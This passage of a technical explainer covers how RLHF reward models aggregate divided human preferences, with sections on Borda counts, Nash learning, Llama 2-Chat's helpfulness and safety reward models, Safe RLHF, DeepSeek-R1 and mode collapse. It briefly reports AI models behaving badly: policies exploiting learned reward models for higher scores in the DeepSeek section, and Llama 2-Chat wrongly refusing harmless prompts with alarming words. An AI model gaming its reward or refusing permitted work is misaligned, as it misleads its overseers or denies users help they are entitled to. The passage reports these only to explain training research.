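| A over B | 60% | 42% |
| A over C | 60% | 78% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

A beats each rival 60% of the time, so its Borda count is 0.6. B beats A 40% of the time and always beats C, so its count is 0.7. C's count is 0.2. The reward model therefore scores B highest, although 60% of annotators prefer A to B. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) uses the same split among five annotators to show that a fully optimized policy can settle on an answer that loses a majority vote.

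The result follows from how training adjusts the scores. An answer's score rises while the answer wins more often than the model predicts and falls while it wins less often. Training stops when, for every answer a,

average over rivals b of σ( r(a) − r(b) ) = average over rivals b of P(a preferred to b).

In the table, the fitted win rates for A are 42% and 78%, which average to 60%, as do the annotators' win rates. The model can't match all three comparisons separately because three scores have only two independent margins, so it matches each answer's average win rate instead. A higher score means a higher predicted average, so the scores rank the answers in the same order as the annotators' averages.

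If the developer removes C, A comes out ahead, winning 60% of its comparisons to B's 40%. B led only because of how the two answers did against C, which may not matter to a user choosing between A and B.

B is still a defensible choice, because every annotator ranks it first or second, while 40% rank A last. Halpern and colleagues explain that the Borda count favors answers with broad acceptance over answers with narrow majorities, and that critics think this rewards blandness. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that the rule also gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 60% falsely ranked C above B, B's Borda count would fall to 0.4 and their favorite, A, would win.

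Data cleaning can also change the winner. According to Halpern and colleagues, many developers reduce each comparison to its majority vote before training, which replaces the Borda count with the Copeland rule, a ranking by the number of majority contests won. A would then come first because it beats both rivals by majority. In *Differential Voting*, An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026) design training losses that implement the Copeland rule and other voting rules directly, so developers can choose a rule deliberately.

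### What the theorem assumes

Siththaranjan and colleagues assume unlimited data, a reward model that can give each answer any score, and pairs drawn uniformly from the possible answers. In their simulation with known utilities, the learned scores closely followed the Borda count.

In practice, some answers appear in comparisons much more often than others because a language model writes them more often. Halpern and colleagues prove a version of the theorem that weights each rival by how often it appears. In the example, if the language model writes A and B equally often, B scores above A only when C makes up more than a fifth of the sampled answers. Paraphrases of C would add to its share, so whether B scores above A can depend on how many ways there are to word C, even though nobody ranks C first. The review describes a correction that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbors,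 though someone still has to decide what counts as close.

In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) conclude from this dependence that once training changes the policy's answers, a reward model fitted to comparisons of the new answers may rank them differently, even if nobody's preferences have changed.

The assumption of full flexibility also matters, because a real reward model uses the same parameters to score every answer, so improving its fit on one comparison can worsen it on another. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a simple reward model that adds up weighted features of each answer can give the lower score to the answer every annotator prefers, which a fully flexible model could not do.

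DPO also ranks answers by Borda count if the starting policy gives them all equal probability. In *An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules*, Holliday, Lesnikowski and Maura-Rivero (2026) show that the resemblance is limited, using OpenAI's CoVal dataset, in which about 17 people ranked four answers to each prompt. In one case, adding a person who ranked an answer first cut its calculated probability under DPO from 87% to 27%. Adding such a person never hurts the answer under a standard voting rule based on Borda counts. The starting policy in that case put nearly all its probability on one answer. When the starting policy gave all answers equal probability, they found only negligible effects of this kind.

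### Strength of preference

The Borda count records how often an answer wins but not how much the choice matters to each person. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical chatbot for college applicants. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students.

Suppose that information about the grant has a utility of −1 for 80% of users and +10 for the other 20%, and that leaving it out has a utility of 0 for everyone. The average utility of including it is

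0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 10 = 1.2,

so including it is better on average. But 80% of the labels favor leaving it out, which gives the omission a reward margin of 1.39. The policy learns to say less about the grant.

No training algorithm could reliably correct this from the labels alone. If the information were worth only 3 to the low-income students, its average utility would be −0.2 and leaving it out would be better. The labels would be the same, though, so any method that gets one case right gets the other wrong. Siththaranjan and colleagues use a similar pair of cases to prove that comparisons with hidden context can't always identify which answer has the higher average utility, even with unlimited data.

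Random variation in people's choices adds only a little information. If each user followed a Bradley-Terry model with these utilities, 41.5% of labels would favor the grant information when it is worth 10 to the minority, and 40.6% would when it is worth 3. Halpern and colleagues note that populations with different average utilities can still produce identical percentages. They also describe results in which, under certain conditions, two comparisons from each annotator provide enough information about the mix of preferences to optimize other measures of welfare.

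Siththaranjan and colleagues note that an answer's Borda count equals its percentile rank among all the answers in a context, averaged over contexts. This rank leaves out how strongly people prefer an answer, which can top someone's list whether they badly need it or only slightly prefer it. In the simulation, some answers were worth either double their average value or nothing, depending on a hidden coin flip. By the definition of the Borda count, an answer of this kind worth 0.9 on average ranks level with an undisputed answer worth 0.4. One advantage of ignoring strength of preference is that a small group with extreme preferences can't dominate the result.

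Averaging gives the same ranking as expected utility when the hidden context acts like random noise that is independent for each answer and has the same distribution for all of them, with positive and negative errors equally likely. Ordinary lapses of attention might come close to meeting this condition. The grant example doesn't meet it, because the hidden context strongly affects one option and leaves the other unchanged.

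A reward model can fail to rank the best answer first even when a majority prefers the answer with the higher average utility in every pair. Siththaranjan and colleagues construct such a case with three answers whose average utilities are 6, 2.8 and 2. The reward model ranks the answer worth 2.8 first because people prefer it to the weakest answer 90% of the time, while they prefer the answer worth 6 to each of the others only 60% of the time.

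In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) calculate how much average utility this averaging can lose. They put utilities on a scale from 0 to 1 and assume that each person follows a Bradley-Terry model, where k sets how sharply choices respond to differences in utility. At k = 10, a person choosing between two answers whose utilities differ by 0.3 picks the better one about 95% of the time. If each person supplies only one comparison, every training method has a worst case in which the policy achieves about 2/k of the best possible average utility, or a fifth at k = 10. For large k, the worst case for RLHF is at least about twice as bad even without a KL limit, and with a KL limit it can get exponentially worse as k grows. These are worst cases, so they don't show how much utility a typical reward model loses.

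### Cycles and visible context

Because scores on a single scale are always transitive, a reward model can't represent a cycle among answers to the same prompt. Liu and colleagues prove that, leaving ties aside, some set of scores agrees with every majority preference exactly when those preferences contain no cycle. Even when such scores exist, Bradley-Terry training may not find them, as the 60–40 example shows.

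It is unclear how common cycles are. In Liu and colleagues' simulation, about 6% of the possible ways to divide a population among rankings of three answers produced a cycle. They also prove that when a fixed number of annotators draw their rankings at random from a standard model, a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of answers grows. The population in that model has no cycle, because the chance that a random person prefers one answer to another follows the Bradley-Terry formula exactly. The cycles arise because a small panel's majorities differ from the population's by chance.

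Developers may have good reason to treat some cycles in preference labels (A over B, B over C, C over A) as errors. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a family of reward models, acknowledges that human preferences are often intransitive and depend on context. It still uses the Bradley-Terry model as a smooth approximation, and it corrects or gives less weight to labels that form cycles contradicting a trusted reward model.

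A reward model can account for context that appears in the prompt because it can score the same answers differently for each prompt. Suppose annotators prefer answer A to B when the user is a tradesperson, B to C when the user is a parent, and C to A when the user is a building inspector. One reward model can learn all three preferences if the prompt identifies the user. Otherwise, the labels form a cycle that no single set of scores can satisfy.

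When Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on the original combined labels from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, the models scored answers to harmful prompts by harmlessness and answers to ordinary prompts by helpfulness. This supports Bai and colleagues' suggestion that their own reward models first classified the prompt. Conflicting labels can therefore produce scoring that changes with the context, as long as the input reveals the context. The model averages over whatever conflict remains.

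### Nash learning

Munos and colleagues propose Nash learning from human feedback, which keeps cyclic preferences by replacing the reward model with a preference model. The preference model takes a prompt and two answers and predicts the chance that a person prefers the first. Because it makes a separate prediction for each pair, it can represent a preference for A over B, B over C and C over A. With perfect training, its predictions also don't depend on how often each pair appeared in the data. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* traces the method's learning objective to slightly earlier theoretical work.

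Without scores, there may be no best answer for the policy to aim for. The objective is instead a policy that no rival policy can beat more than half the time:

π* = the policy π that maximizes the lowest value, over all rivals π′, of P(π preferred to π′).

In game theory, this is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing only their own. If A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by a two-thirds majority, a policy that always gives A loses two-thirds of the time to one that always gives C. A policy that gives each answer a third of the time wins half its comparisons against any rival.

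During training, the current policy and a second policy each generate an answer. The reward is the preference model's estimate of the chance that a person would prefer the current policy's answer. In the main version, the second policy is a blend of the current policy and the starting one, and the usual KL penalty applies.

The Nash mixture also changes smoothly with the population. In another example from Munos and colleagues, three groups of nearly equal size each have one strong preference, and together these preferences form a cycle. If one group is a percentage point smaller than a third of the population, reward training without a KL penalty produces a policy that always gives the same answer, whereas the Nash policy gives the three answers 34%, 34% and 32% of the time. If that group is slightly larger than a third, the reward-trained policy always gives a different answer, but the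 Nash mixture barely changes.

Nash learning protects minorities less than this example suggests. Liu and colleagues prove that, without a KL penalty, it always gives the answer that beats every other by majority, if there is one. In the 60–40 example, it would always give A, which 40% of annotators rank last. It would also leave out the grant information, because 80% of users prefer the answer without it. But Gölz and colleagues show that, with or without a KL limit, Nash learning's worst-case loss of average utility is essentially the smallest possible for any method that uses one comparison per person.

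Experiments so far provide limited evidence for Nash learning. Munos and colleagues trained models to summarize text and had a large language model judge the summaries. The judge picked those from the best Nash-trained model over those from an RLHF-trained one 59.8% of the time. The researchers caution that the preference model and the reward model may have differed in quality, and say they didn't intend the test to show which method is better.

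Holliday and colleagues also found that when the KL penalty is weak, Nash learning can make an answer less likely because someone ranked it higher. For complete rankings, they prove that this can happen whenever the penalty's weight is below 0.125, and Munos and colleagues reported results at 0.008. In one CoVal example, moving an answer up in one person's ranking lowered its probability from 59% to 45%. The order of training can matter even more. When Holliday and colleagues split one prompt's annotators into two groups and applied the method to each group in turn, the final policy almost always gave one answer or almost always gave another, depending on which group came first. With a weak penalty, at least 18% of the prompts had some effect of this kind. Holliday and colleagues don't think these problems are a reason to reject Nash learning, but the results show that keeping cycles creates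 problems too.

A reward model can also combine a single score with a component for cyclic preferences. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) takes this approach. In one category of RewardBench 2, a test for reward models, it raised accuracy from 55.9% with the Bradley-Terry model to 57.6%. The gain may be small because cycles are uncommon in the test, or because the added component captures them poorly.

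### Distributional preference learning

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, a method for detecting where hidden context has influenced the labels, not for recovering cycles. Like the later methods of Zhang and colleagues and of Fang and colleagues, it gives each answer a range of possible scores. Here the range represents how the answer's value varies with the hidden context. One version predicts a mean and a variance, and the categorical version divides the probability among ten evenly spaced scores. More data shouldn't make the range disappear, because it isn't meant to represent uncertainty from having too few labels.

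The ranges provide a measure of how much of the variation in scores comes from the answers themselves:

explained variance = variance of the mean scores / (variance of the mean scores + average variance within each answer's range).

A ratio of 1 means that hidden context has no effect. The ratio doesn't depend on the scale of the scores, which can't be inferred from choices alone.

For the test, Siththaranjan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on Anthropic's comparisons. The annotators' instruction could be inferred from the original prompts, so the researchers first hid it by having GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data under the opposite instruction. When GPT-3.5 followed the same instruction as the annotators, it agreed with their labels 63% of the time.

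| Training data | Explained variance, mean and variance | Explained variance, categorical |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Combined | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Both versions had their lowest explained variance on the combined data, as they should if they detect the hidden instruction. But a value is hard to interpret without a comparison, because 0.53 came from the combined data in one version and from harmlessness data alone in the other. A developer with a single mixed dataset wouldn't know what value to expect without the conflict. Because the data was relabeled, the experiment also doesn't show how much hidden conflict the original dataset contains.

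Siththaranjan and colleagues then used the ranges to choose between answers. They tested the reward models on 187 prompts, each with one safe and one harmful answer, and separately measured their accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons. The risk-averse versions score an answer by the 1st percentile of its range instead of its average. For a normal distribution, this is the mean minus 2.33 standard deviations. A harmful answer with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.5 would score −1.5. This is below the score of a safe answer with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, which would be −0.2.

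| Reward model | Training data | Favored the harmful answer | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Combined | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance | Combined | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, risk-averse | Combined | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical | Combined | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, risk-averse | Combined | 13.4% | 66.2% |

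The standard combined model favored the harmful answer on 47 of the 187 prompts, and the risk-averse categorical model did so on 25. Both new versions, which predict a range, did worse than the standard model until the researchers added risk aversion. With risk aversion, helpfulness accuracy was about two percentage points lower than the standard model's. Siththaranjan and colleagues didn't train policies on the reward models, so the effect on a chatbot's behavior is unknown.

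Risk aversion suits this test because the answers that drew conflicting labels were the harmful ones, which the model was meant to avoid. It would not help the low-income applicants. With the utilities above, the worst case is −1 for including the grant information and 0 for leaving it out, so a risk-averse model would also leave it out. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that a developer could instead train separate models for helpfulness and harmlessness and combine their scores explicitly, if someone has recorded which instruction produced each label.

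## The two reward models of Llama 2-Chat

Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) describe in *Llama 2* how Meta built Llama 2-Chat, a family of chat models with up to 70 billion parameters. Meta kept its helpfulness and safety labels apart and trained a reward model for each. The researchers cite Anthropic's finding that helpfulness and safety can conflict, which makes it hard for one reward model to judge both well. They argue that using two models makes the task easier, because a single model has to distinguish adversarial prompts from ordinary ones as well as pick the better answer.

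### Training data and accuracy

Meta collected about 1.4 million comparisons. Annotators wrote a prompt, chose between two answers and marked how much better their choice was. For the safety comparisons, they wrote adversarial prompts, picked the safer answer according to written guidelines and recorded which answers were safe. Both answers were safe in 47% of these comparisons, both were unsafe in 35%, and only the preferred one was safe in 18%. Before training, Meta removed one kind of conflict by leaving out every comparison in which an annotator preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one, because it believed that people would also prefer the safer answer.

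Unlike standard Bradley-Terry training, Meta's also used the strength of each preference:

loss = −log σ( r(x, preferred answer) − r(x, rejected answer) − m ),

where m is larger for stronger preferences. This helps less than one might expect when a minority cares much more than the majority. In the Pell Grant example, 80% of users slightly prefer an answer without the grant information and 20% strongly prefer one with it. If m is 0 for the majority, then even an enormous m for the minority only reduces the margin in favor of leaving the information out from 1.39 to 1.10.

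Meta trained the helpfulness reward model on all of its helpfulness comparisons, combined with equal parts of other data sampled from its safety comparisons and from public datasets. The safety reward model's data was 90% safety comparisons, including Anthropic's harmlessness set, and 10% helpfulness comparisons. Touvron and colleagues found that the helpfulness comparisons were especially useful for choosing between two safe answers.

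| Test comparisons | Helpfulness model | Safety model |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, helpfulness | 63.2% | 56.2% |
| Meta, safety | 62.8% | 64.5% |
| Anthropic, helpfulness | 72.0% | 55.4% |
| Anthropic, harmlessness | 71.0% | 74.7% |

Each of Meta's two reward models was more accurate on its own kind of comparison, but the helpfulness model was less than two points behind on Meta's safety test. Anthropic's specialist models had scored far below chance on the other kind of comparison. This difference probably comes from Meta's mixed training data, and it suggests that one model can learn much of both tasks. Meta's figures compare its two models only with each other, so they don't show that a single model trained on everything would have done worse.

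### How far the two aims diverge

A later benchmark seems to show that reward models that are good at judging helpfulness are bad at judging harmlessness. *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) tested 19 reward models and AI judges on picking the best of several answers. Among ten of the strongest, the helpfulness and harmlessness rankings had a correlation of −0.57. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, ranked first of the ten on helpfulness and last on harmlessness.

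Selection could explain much of this result. A model that is weak on one aim can reach the top ten only if it is strong on the other, which produces a negative correlation even when the two abilities are unrelated. Across all 19 models, the correlation in the same published scores is about +0.55, so models that did better on one aim tended to do better on the other. Zhou and colleagues also note that some AI judges gave neutral verdicts on harmful material because of their own safety policies, which would lower their harmlessness scores. The labels came from GPT-4, which matched human annotators on about three-quarters of a sample.

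The benchmark ranks reward models, whereas training depends on how answers rank for helpfulness and for safety. Meta's examples are more direct evidence that these two rankings conflict. When a user asked how a Ponzi scheme works and how its masterminds set it up, Llama 2-Chat wrote an explanation that scored 0.98 for helpfulness and 0.21 for safety, on scales from 0 to 1. A refusal to help someone sell cars that don't run scored 0.20 for helpfulness and 0.95 for safety. Touvron and colleagues picked these examples to illustrate the tension, so the examples don't show how common it is.

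### The switching rule

To train the policy with PPO, Meta had to turn the two scores into one. It had tagged the prompts in its dataset that might lead to unsafe answers, and it used this rule:

combined score = safety score, if the prompt has a tag or the safety score is below 0.15;
combined score = helpfulness score, otherwise.

Suppose an untagged prompt has two possible answers. Answer A scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.10 for safety, and answer B scores 0.4 and 0.8. A's safety score is below 0.15, so its combined score is its safety score, 0.10. B's combined score is its helpfulness score, 0.4, so B wins. If A's safety score were 0.20, its combined score would be 0.9 and A would win. On a tagged prompt, B would win in both cases.

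A weighted sum would change much less. If the combined score were helpfulness plus safety, A would score 1.00 in the first case and 1.10 in the second, and B would win both times with 1.20. Under Meta's rule, an answer to an untagged prompt gains a lot by crossing the safety threshold and nothing by becoming safer after that.

The 0.15 safety threshold also misclassified some answers. On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the answers that scored below it were unsafe, but only 55% of the unsafe answers scored below it. The rule can also favor an unsafe answer over a harmless but useless one, because it compares safety scores with helpfulness scores as if they measured the same thing. For example, if an untagged prompt gets an unsafe answer with a safety score of 0.14 and a safe refusal with a helpfulness score of 0.05, the unsafe answer gets the higher reward.

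Before training, Meta used log(score / (1 − score)) to convert the combined score from the 0-to-1 scale back to the unlimited scale on which reward margins are defined. In the example, A's score of 0.10 becomes −2.20 and B's 0.40 becomes −0.41. Meta then "whitened" the results by shifting and rescaling them to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Neither step changes which answer scores higher, but together they made training more stable and kept the reward in proportion to the usual KL penalty, which Meta subtracted from it.

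Meta set the penalty's weight, β, to 0.01 for the models with 7 and 13 billion parameters and to 0.005 for the two larger ones. At 0.01, the penalty cancels a one-standard-deviation gain in reward only when the KL term reaches 100, so the constraint was weak. Meta also limited training to 200 to 400 steps and used held-out prompts to decide when to stop.

The policy receives the prompt but not the tag, so at this stage the reward can again depend on hidden context. The explanation of Ponzi schemes would score 0.98 if its prompt were untagged and 0.21 if it were tagged. If Meta had tagged only some of many similar prompts, training would have pushed the policy toward whichever kind of answer scored higher on average across them.

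Llama 2-Chat sometimes mistook harmless requests for harmful ones because they contained alarming words. When Touvron and colleagues increased the amount of safety tuning data, average helpfulness scores stayed the same, but the model wrongly refused more harmless prompts. These refusals remained rare on ordinary prompts, at about 0.05%, but were much more common on 210 prompts chosen to look dangerous, such as a request for a recipe for "Christmas Crack", a sweet. The experiment varied the amount of data, not the number of reward models, so it doesn't show whether using separate reward models for helpfulness and safety made these mistakes more or less likely.

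### One number for each answer

A developer can train any number of reward models, but PPO needs a single score for each prompt and answer. Once the reward models and the rule for combining them are fixed, they act as one reward function R(x, y), which ranks all possible answers to a prompt in a transitive order. Adding another signal, such as user feedback, changes the order, but each prompt still has only one.

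Meta's rule therefore defines one objective that varies with the prompt. It rewards safety on tagged prompts and helpfulness on the rest, as long as the answer clears the threshold. Separate reward models don't by themselves give a policy separate goals, and a single reward model doesn't guarantee a fixed trade-off. The reward function also doesn't determine whether the policy learns one rule for both kinds of prompt or two unconnected habits.

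The argument holds only if the rule stays fixed. In Nash learning the rule changes, because an answer's reward depends on a rival policy that changes during training. Meta kept its rule fixed within each training run but retrained its reward models as new comparisons arrived, so the objective could change between the five successive versions of the policy.

### An adjustable trade-off in Safe RLHF

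*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan et al., 2023) adjusts the trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness during a single training run. Annotators judged the same pairs of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, and also labeled each answer safe or unsafe. The data could therefore record that a bomb recipe was both the more helpful answer and the more harmful one. Annotators agreed on 69.0% of helpfulness judgments and 66.5% of safety judgments, compared with 61.7% when they gave a single overall preference. Some of the disagreement in ordinary comparison labels may thus come from asking annotators to judge helpfulness and harmlessness in one question.

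The helpfulness labels trained a reward model and the harmlessness labels trained a cost model, which gives harmful answers a positive cost and safe ones a negative cost. The policy then had to earn as much reward as possible while keeping its average cost below a limit. At each step, it was trained on

score = reward − λ · cost,

where λ is a multiplier that the algorithm adjusts. When the average cost is above the limit, λ rises and harm counts for more. When the average is below the limit, λ falls.

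Suppose answer A has a reward of 3 and a cost of 1.5, and answer B has a reward of 1 and a cost of −1. At λ = 1, A scores 1.5 and B scores 2, so B ranks higher. At λ = 0.5, A scores 2.25 and B scores 1.5, so A ranks higher. The order flips at λ = 0.8. The ranking of the same two answers to the same prompt can therefore change during training because the policy has become more or less harmful on other prompts.

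| Method | Score used in training | Trade-off within a run |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Reward minus a fixed multiple of cost | Fixed, and the same for every prompt |
| Llama 2-Chat | Safety or helpfulness score, depending on the tag and threshold | Fixed, but different for different prompts |
| Safe RLHF | Reward minus λ times cost | Shifts whenever λ changes |

The multiplier λ shifts during training, but with a KL penalty, and if some policy can stay strictly within the limit, a plain weighted sum with some fixed λ has the same optimal policy. The algorithm in effect searches for that λ, and the objective stops changing if λ settles. If training stops while λ is still changing, the policy may keep behavior it learned under an earlier trade-off.

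The adjustable multiplier did better than the seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100 that Dai and colleagues tried. They trained a policy with each weight and had GPT-4 judge the answers. Very low and very high weights improved one aim at the expense of the other, and weights of 1 and 2 still did worse than Safe RLHF. But they tested nothing between 1 and 2 or between 2 and 5, so a better fixed weight may exist. After three rounds of Safe RLHF, the share of harmful answers on their test prompts fell from 53.1% to 2.5%, and human judges also rated the final model more helpful than the original.

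The limit applies only to the average, so very safe answers to some prompts can make up for harmful answers to others. Dai and colleagues would have preferred to require every answer to be safe, but they found this hard to enforce with reinforcement learning.

Later work handles the trade-off differently. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) proposes replacing the moving multiplier with a fixed penalty. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the language model unchanged and applies the trade-off while the model generates an answer, so a developer could adjust the trade-off without retraining.

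### Human comparisons beside other rewards

Since Llama 2, developers have replaced many human comparisons with automatic checks. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes using fixed rules wherever they can verify an answer, such as comparing a math result with the known solution or running code against tests. A learned reward model scored responses to prompts without a definite answer, such as creative writing. These checks remove disagreement about whether an answer is correct, but someone still has to decide what to check.

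*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1. An early version, R1-Zero, learned only from rules that checked its answers and their format. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for reasoning because it had seen policies exploit them, getting higher scores without giving better answers. For the final R1, DeepSeek added separate reward models for helpfulness and safety.

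DeepSeek trained R1's helpfulness reward model on preferences from DeepSeek-V3, not from people. DeepSeek-V3 compared each pair of answers four times, with the answers in random order, and DeepSeek averaged the verdicts. DeepSeek kept only the 66,000 pairs with a clear difference, so the reward model never learned from close calls. For safety, DeepSeek used 106,000 prompts with answers labeled individually as safe or unsafe under written guidelines, rather than compared in pairs.

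In R1's training, each general prompt belonged to either the helpfulness set or the safety set, and its answers received the corresponding reward. This rule is simpler than Meta's, in which a threshold can override the prompt's category. R1's training algorithm scored each answer relative to other answers to the same prompt, so the two reward models' scales did not have to match. DeepSeek added rewards for correct format and for reasoning in a single language to the helpfulness or safety reward, so the policy still received one number per answer.

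DeepSeek used the learned rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage, because longer training against them risked the same exploitation. But DeepSeek's choices don't show how many human comparisons other developers still collect. *What Broke & Why* (November 2026), a guide to this kind of training, recommends automatic checks wherever possible but still describes reward models trained on human preferences or labels as the option for open-ended helpfulness.

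Another alternative for open-ended answers is a rubric, a list of criteria written for a particular prompt. An AI judge checks the answer against each criterion, and the developer combines the results into a single reward, as *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) explains. A rubric for the light-switch question might give three points for correct steps, two for telling the user to turn off the power and one for plain language. An answer with correct steps in plain language but no warning would get four points out of six. Unlike a reward model's parameters, these weights make the trade-off visible. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses rubric scores to train on checkable and partly checkable tasks in the same run. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) merges them with an overall score and the results of code-based checks. It also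 cites recent technical reports, including some from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, as signs that large developers use these kinds of rewards.

Comparison labels can still shape a rubric. In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), one model writes the rubric and another uses it to judge pairs of answers, and both receive a reward when the verdict matches the recorded preference. *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026) trains a judge that scores answers one at a time, also to reproduce the order people preferred.

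Rewarding correct verdicts treats divided labels differently from Bradley-Terry training. If 73 of 100 annotators prefer the practical steps for the light switch, a judge that always chooses those steps matches 73% of the labels, while one that chooses them 73% of the time matches only 61%. This reward therefore favors choosing the majority's answer every time, whereas a Bradley-Terry model would record the size of the majority in the difference between its two scores.

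## From a majority preference to a near-certain output

A policy trained on a Bradley-Terry model's scores usually exaggerates the majorities behind them. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, worked out by how much. If a share p of annotators prefers an answer to its only rival, the ideal policy gives that answer with a probability proportional to

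starting probability × p^(1/β).

Reported values of β, the weight on the KL penalty, typically fall between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises annotators' preferences to a power between 10 and 100.

### Deriving the power law

The result combines two earlier formulas. A well-fitted reward model gives answers A and B a margin of log(p / (1 − p)), and the ideal policy multiplies the starting odds of A over B by exp(margin/β). Substituting the first into the second gives

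odds of A over B = starting odds × (p / (1 − p))^(1/β).

If the starting model gives both answers equal probability, the odds in favor of the majority's answer are as follows.

| Annotators' split | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51:49 | 1.04 to 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 55 to 1 |
| 55:45 | 1.2 to 1 | 7.4 to 1 | about 500 million to 1 |
| 80:20 | 4 to 1 | about 1 million to 1 | about 10⁶⁰ to 1 |

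At β = 0.1, an 80:20 split becomes near-certainty, while a 55:45 split becomes 88:12.

The starting model matters most when annotators are closely divided. If it favors the minority's answer 9 to 1, a model trained on the 55:45 split at β = 0.1 gives the majority's answer only about 45% of the time. For an 80% majority to get the same result at the same β, the starting model would have to favor the minority's answer by more than a million to one.

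Slocum and colleagues extend the result to several answers. In their example, people choose among four ways to reduce income inequality, and 55% pick a higher minimum wage, 20% education, 15% a basic income and 10% lower taxes on the wealthy. With equal starting probabilities and β = 0.1, the policy would recommend the minimum wage 99.996% of the time. This assumes that one set of Bradley-Terry scores fits all the preferences. If no set does, the reward model ranks the answers by Borda count, and training amplifies that ranking. In the earlier example, where 60% of annotators preferred A to B but the reward model scored B higher, the policy would give B about 95% of the time.

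The exponent also depends on the scale of the rewards. Doubling every reward while keeping β fixed doubles the exponent. Meta rescaled its rewards before training Llama 2-Chat, so its β of 0.01 doesn't translate directly into a 100th power.

### Separating the two parts of the penalty

The KL penalty is cross-entropy minus entropy. Cross-entropy measures how unlikely the policy's answers are under the starting model, and entropy measures how varied they are. A single weight, β, controls both, so a developer who raises β to get more varied answers also ties the policy more closely to the starting model.

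Slocum and colleagues give each part its own weight in a method they call Soft Preference Learning (SPL). The policy maximizes

average reward + α · entropy − β · cross-entropy,

and the ideal odds become

odds of A over B = (starting odds)^(β/α) × (p / (1 − p))^(1/α).

Standard training is the case where α equals β. With α = 1 and equal starting probabilities, the policy reproduces the annotators' split exactly. Suppose again that the starting model favors the minority's answer 9 to 1 and annotators split 55:45. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the policy gives the majority's answer 49.5% of the time. Raising β to 1, which makes this standard training, would lower that to 12% because the starting model's preference would keep its full weight.

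Slocum and colleagues attribute the loss of diversity to the KL penalty, but *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximizing average reward causes the loss and the penalty only counteracts it. The formula supports the second explanation, because without the penalty a policy would always give the answer with the highest reward, even if that answer won the vote only 51:49. However, developers can't strengthen the standard penalty's protection of variety without also strengthening its other effects.

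### Diversity and calibration in trained models

Slocum and colleagues trained versions of Mistral-7B, a small open model, with DPO and with SPL. When they asked for 100 two-sentence stories about a doctor and a close relative, the DPO model frequently reused the same name, gender and family relationship. The usual remedy is to raise the sampling temperature, which evens out the probabilities of the possible next words. This made the stories more varied but filled them with non-words. SPL with α twice as large as β also increased variety, with much less damage to the text.

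The researchers then sampled 16 answers to each of 500 prompts and paired each of three diversity measures with each of three quality measures. SPL gave a better trade-off than DPO with a raised temperature on all nine pairs, and beat every other sampling method they tried on six. They also collected 32 answers to each of 60 political statements, and an AI judge scored how much each answer agreed with the statement. The SPL model's positions varied more than the DPO model's.

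Variety helped on hard math problems when the model had many attempts. With 128 attempts at each hard problem from GSM8K, a set of school math questions, the DPO model solved 48.8% and an SPL model 58.3%. Concentrating on the most likely solution is a good strategy when that solution is usually right, and on medium problems DPO led 85.3% to 81.1%. Its lead there was proportionally larger with a single attempt (9.0% to 5.8%).

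A model is well calibrated if, for example, the answers it assigns 70% probability are correct 70% of the time. On two multiple-choice tests, TruthfulQA and MMLU, the DPO model was more overconfident than its starting model. SPL models with a larger α were better calibrated than either, with similar accuracy.

These experiments show that a separate entropy weight is useful, but they don't test the exponent, because nobody compared how often a policy gave an answer with the share of annotators who preferred it. The math result suggests that the trained models were far from the ideal policy. The best SPL model on hard GSM8K problems had an α only 10% larger than β. In theory, this lowers the odds in favor of the majority answer after an 80:20 split from about a million to one to about 300,000 to one. That difference would not show up in 128 attempts, so the model's actual choices were probably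 much less concentrated, or the relevant preferences much closer to even.

### Preference collapse

A year earlier, *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) had traced a similar bias to the starting model. Even at β = 1 and with a perfect reward model, the policy matches annotators' preferences only if the starting model is neutral. If people prefer apples to oranges 70:30 and the starting model favors apples about 4 to 1, the trained policy will favor them 90:10. In the extreme case, which the paper calls preference collapse, the starting model gives an answer almost no probability, and the trained policy almost never gives it, however many people prefer it.

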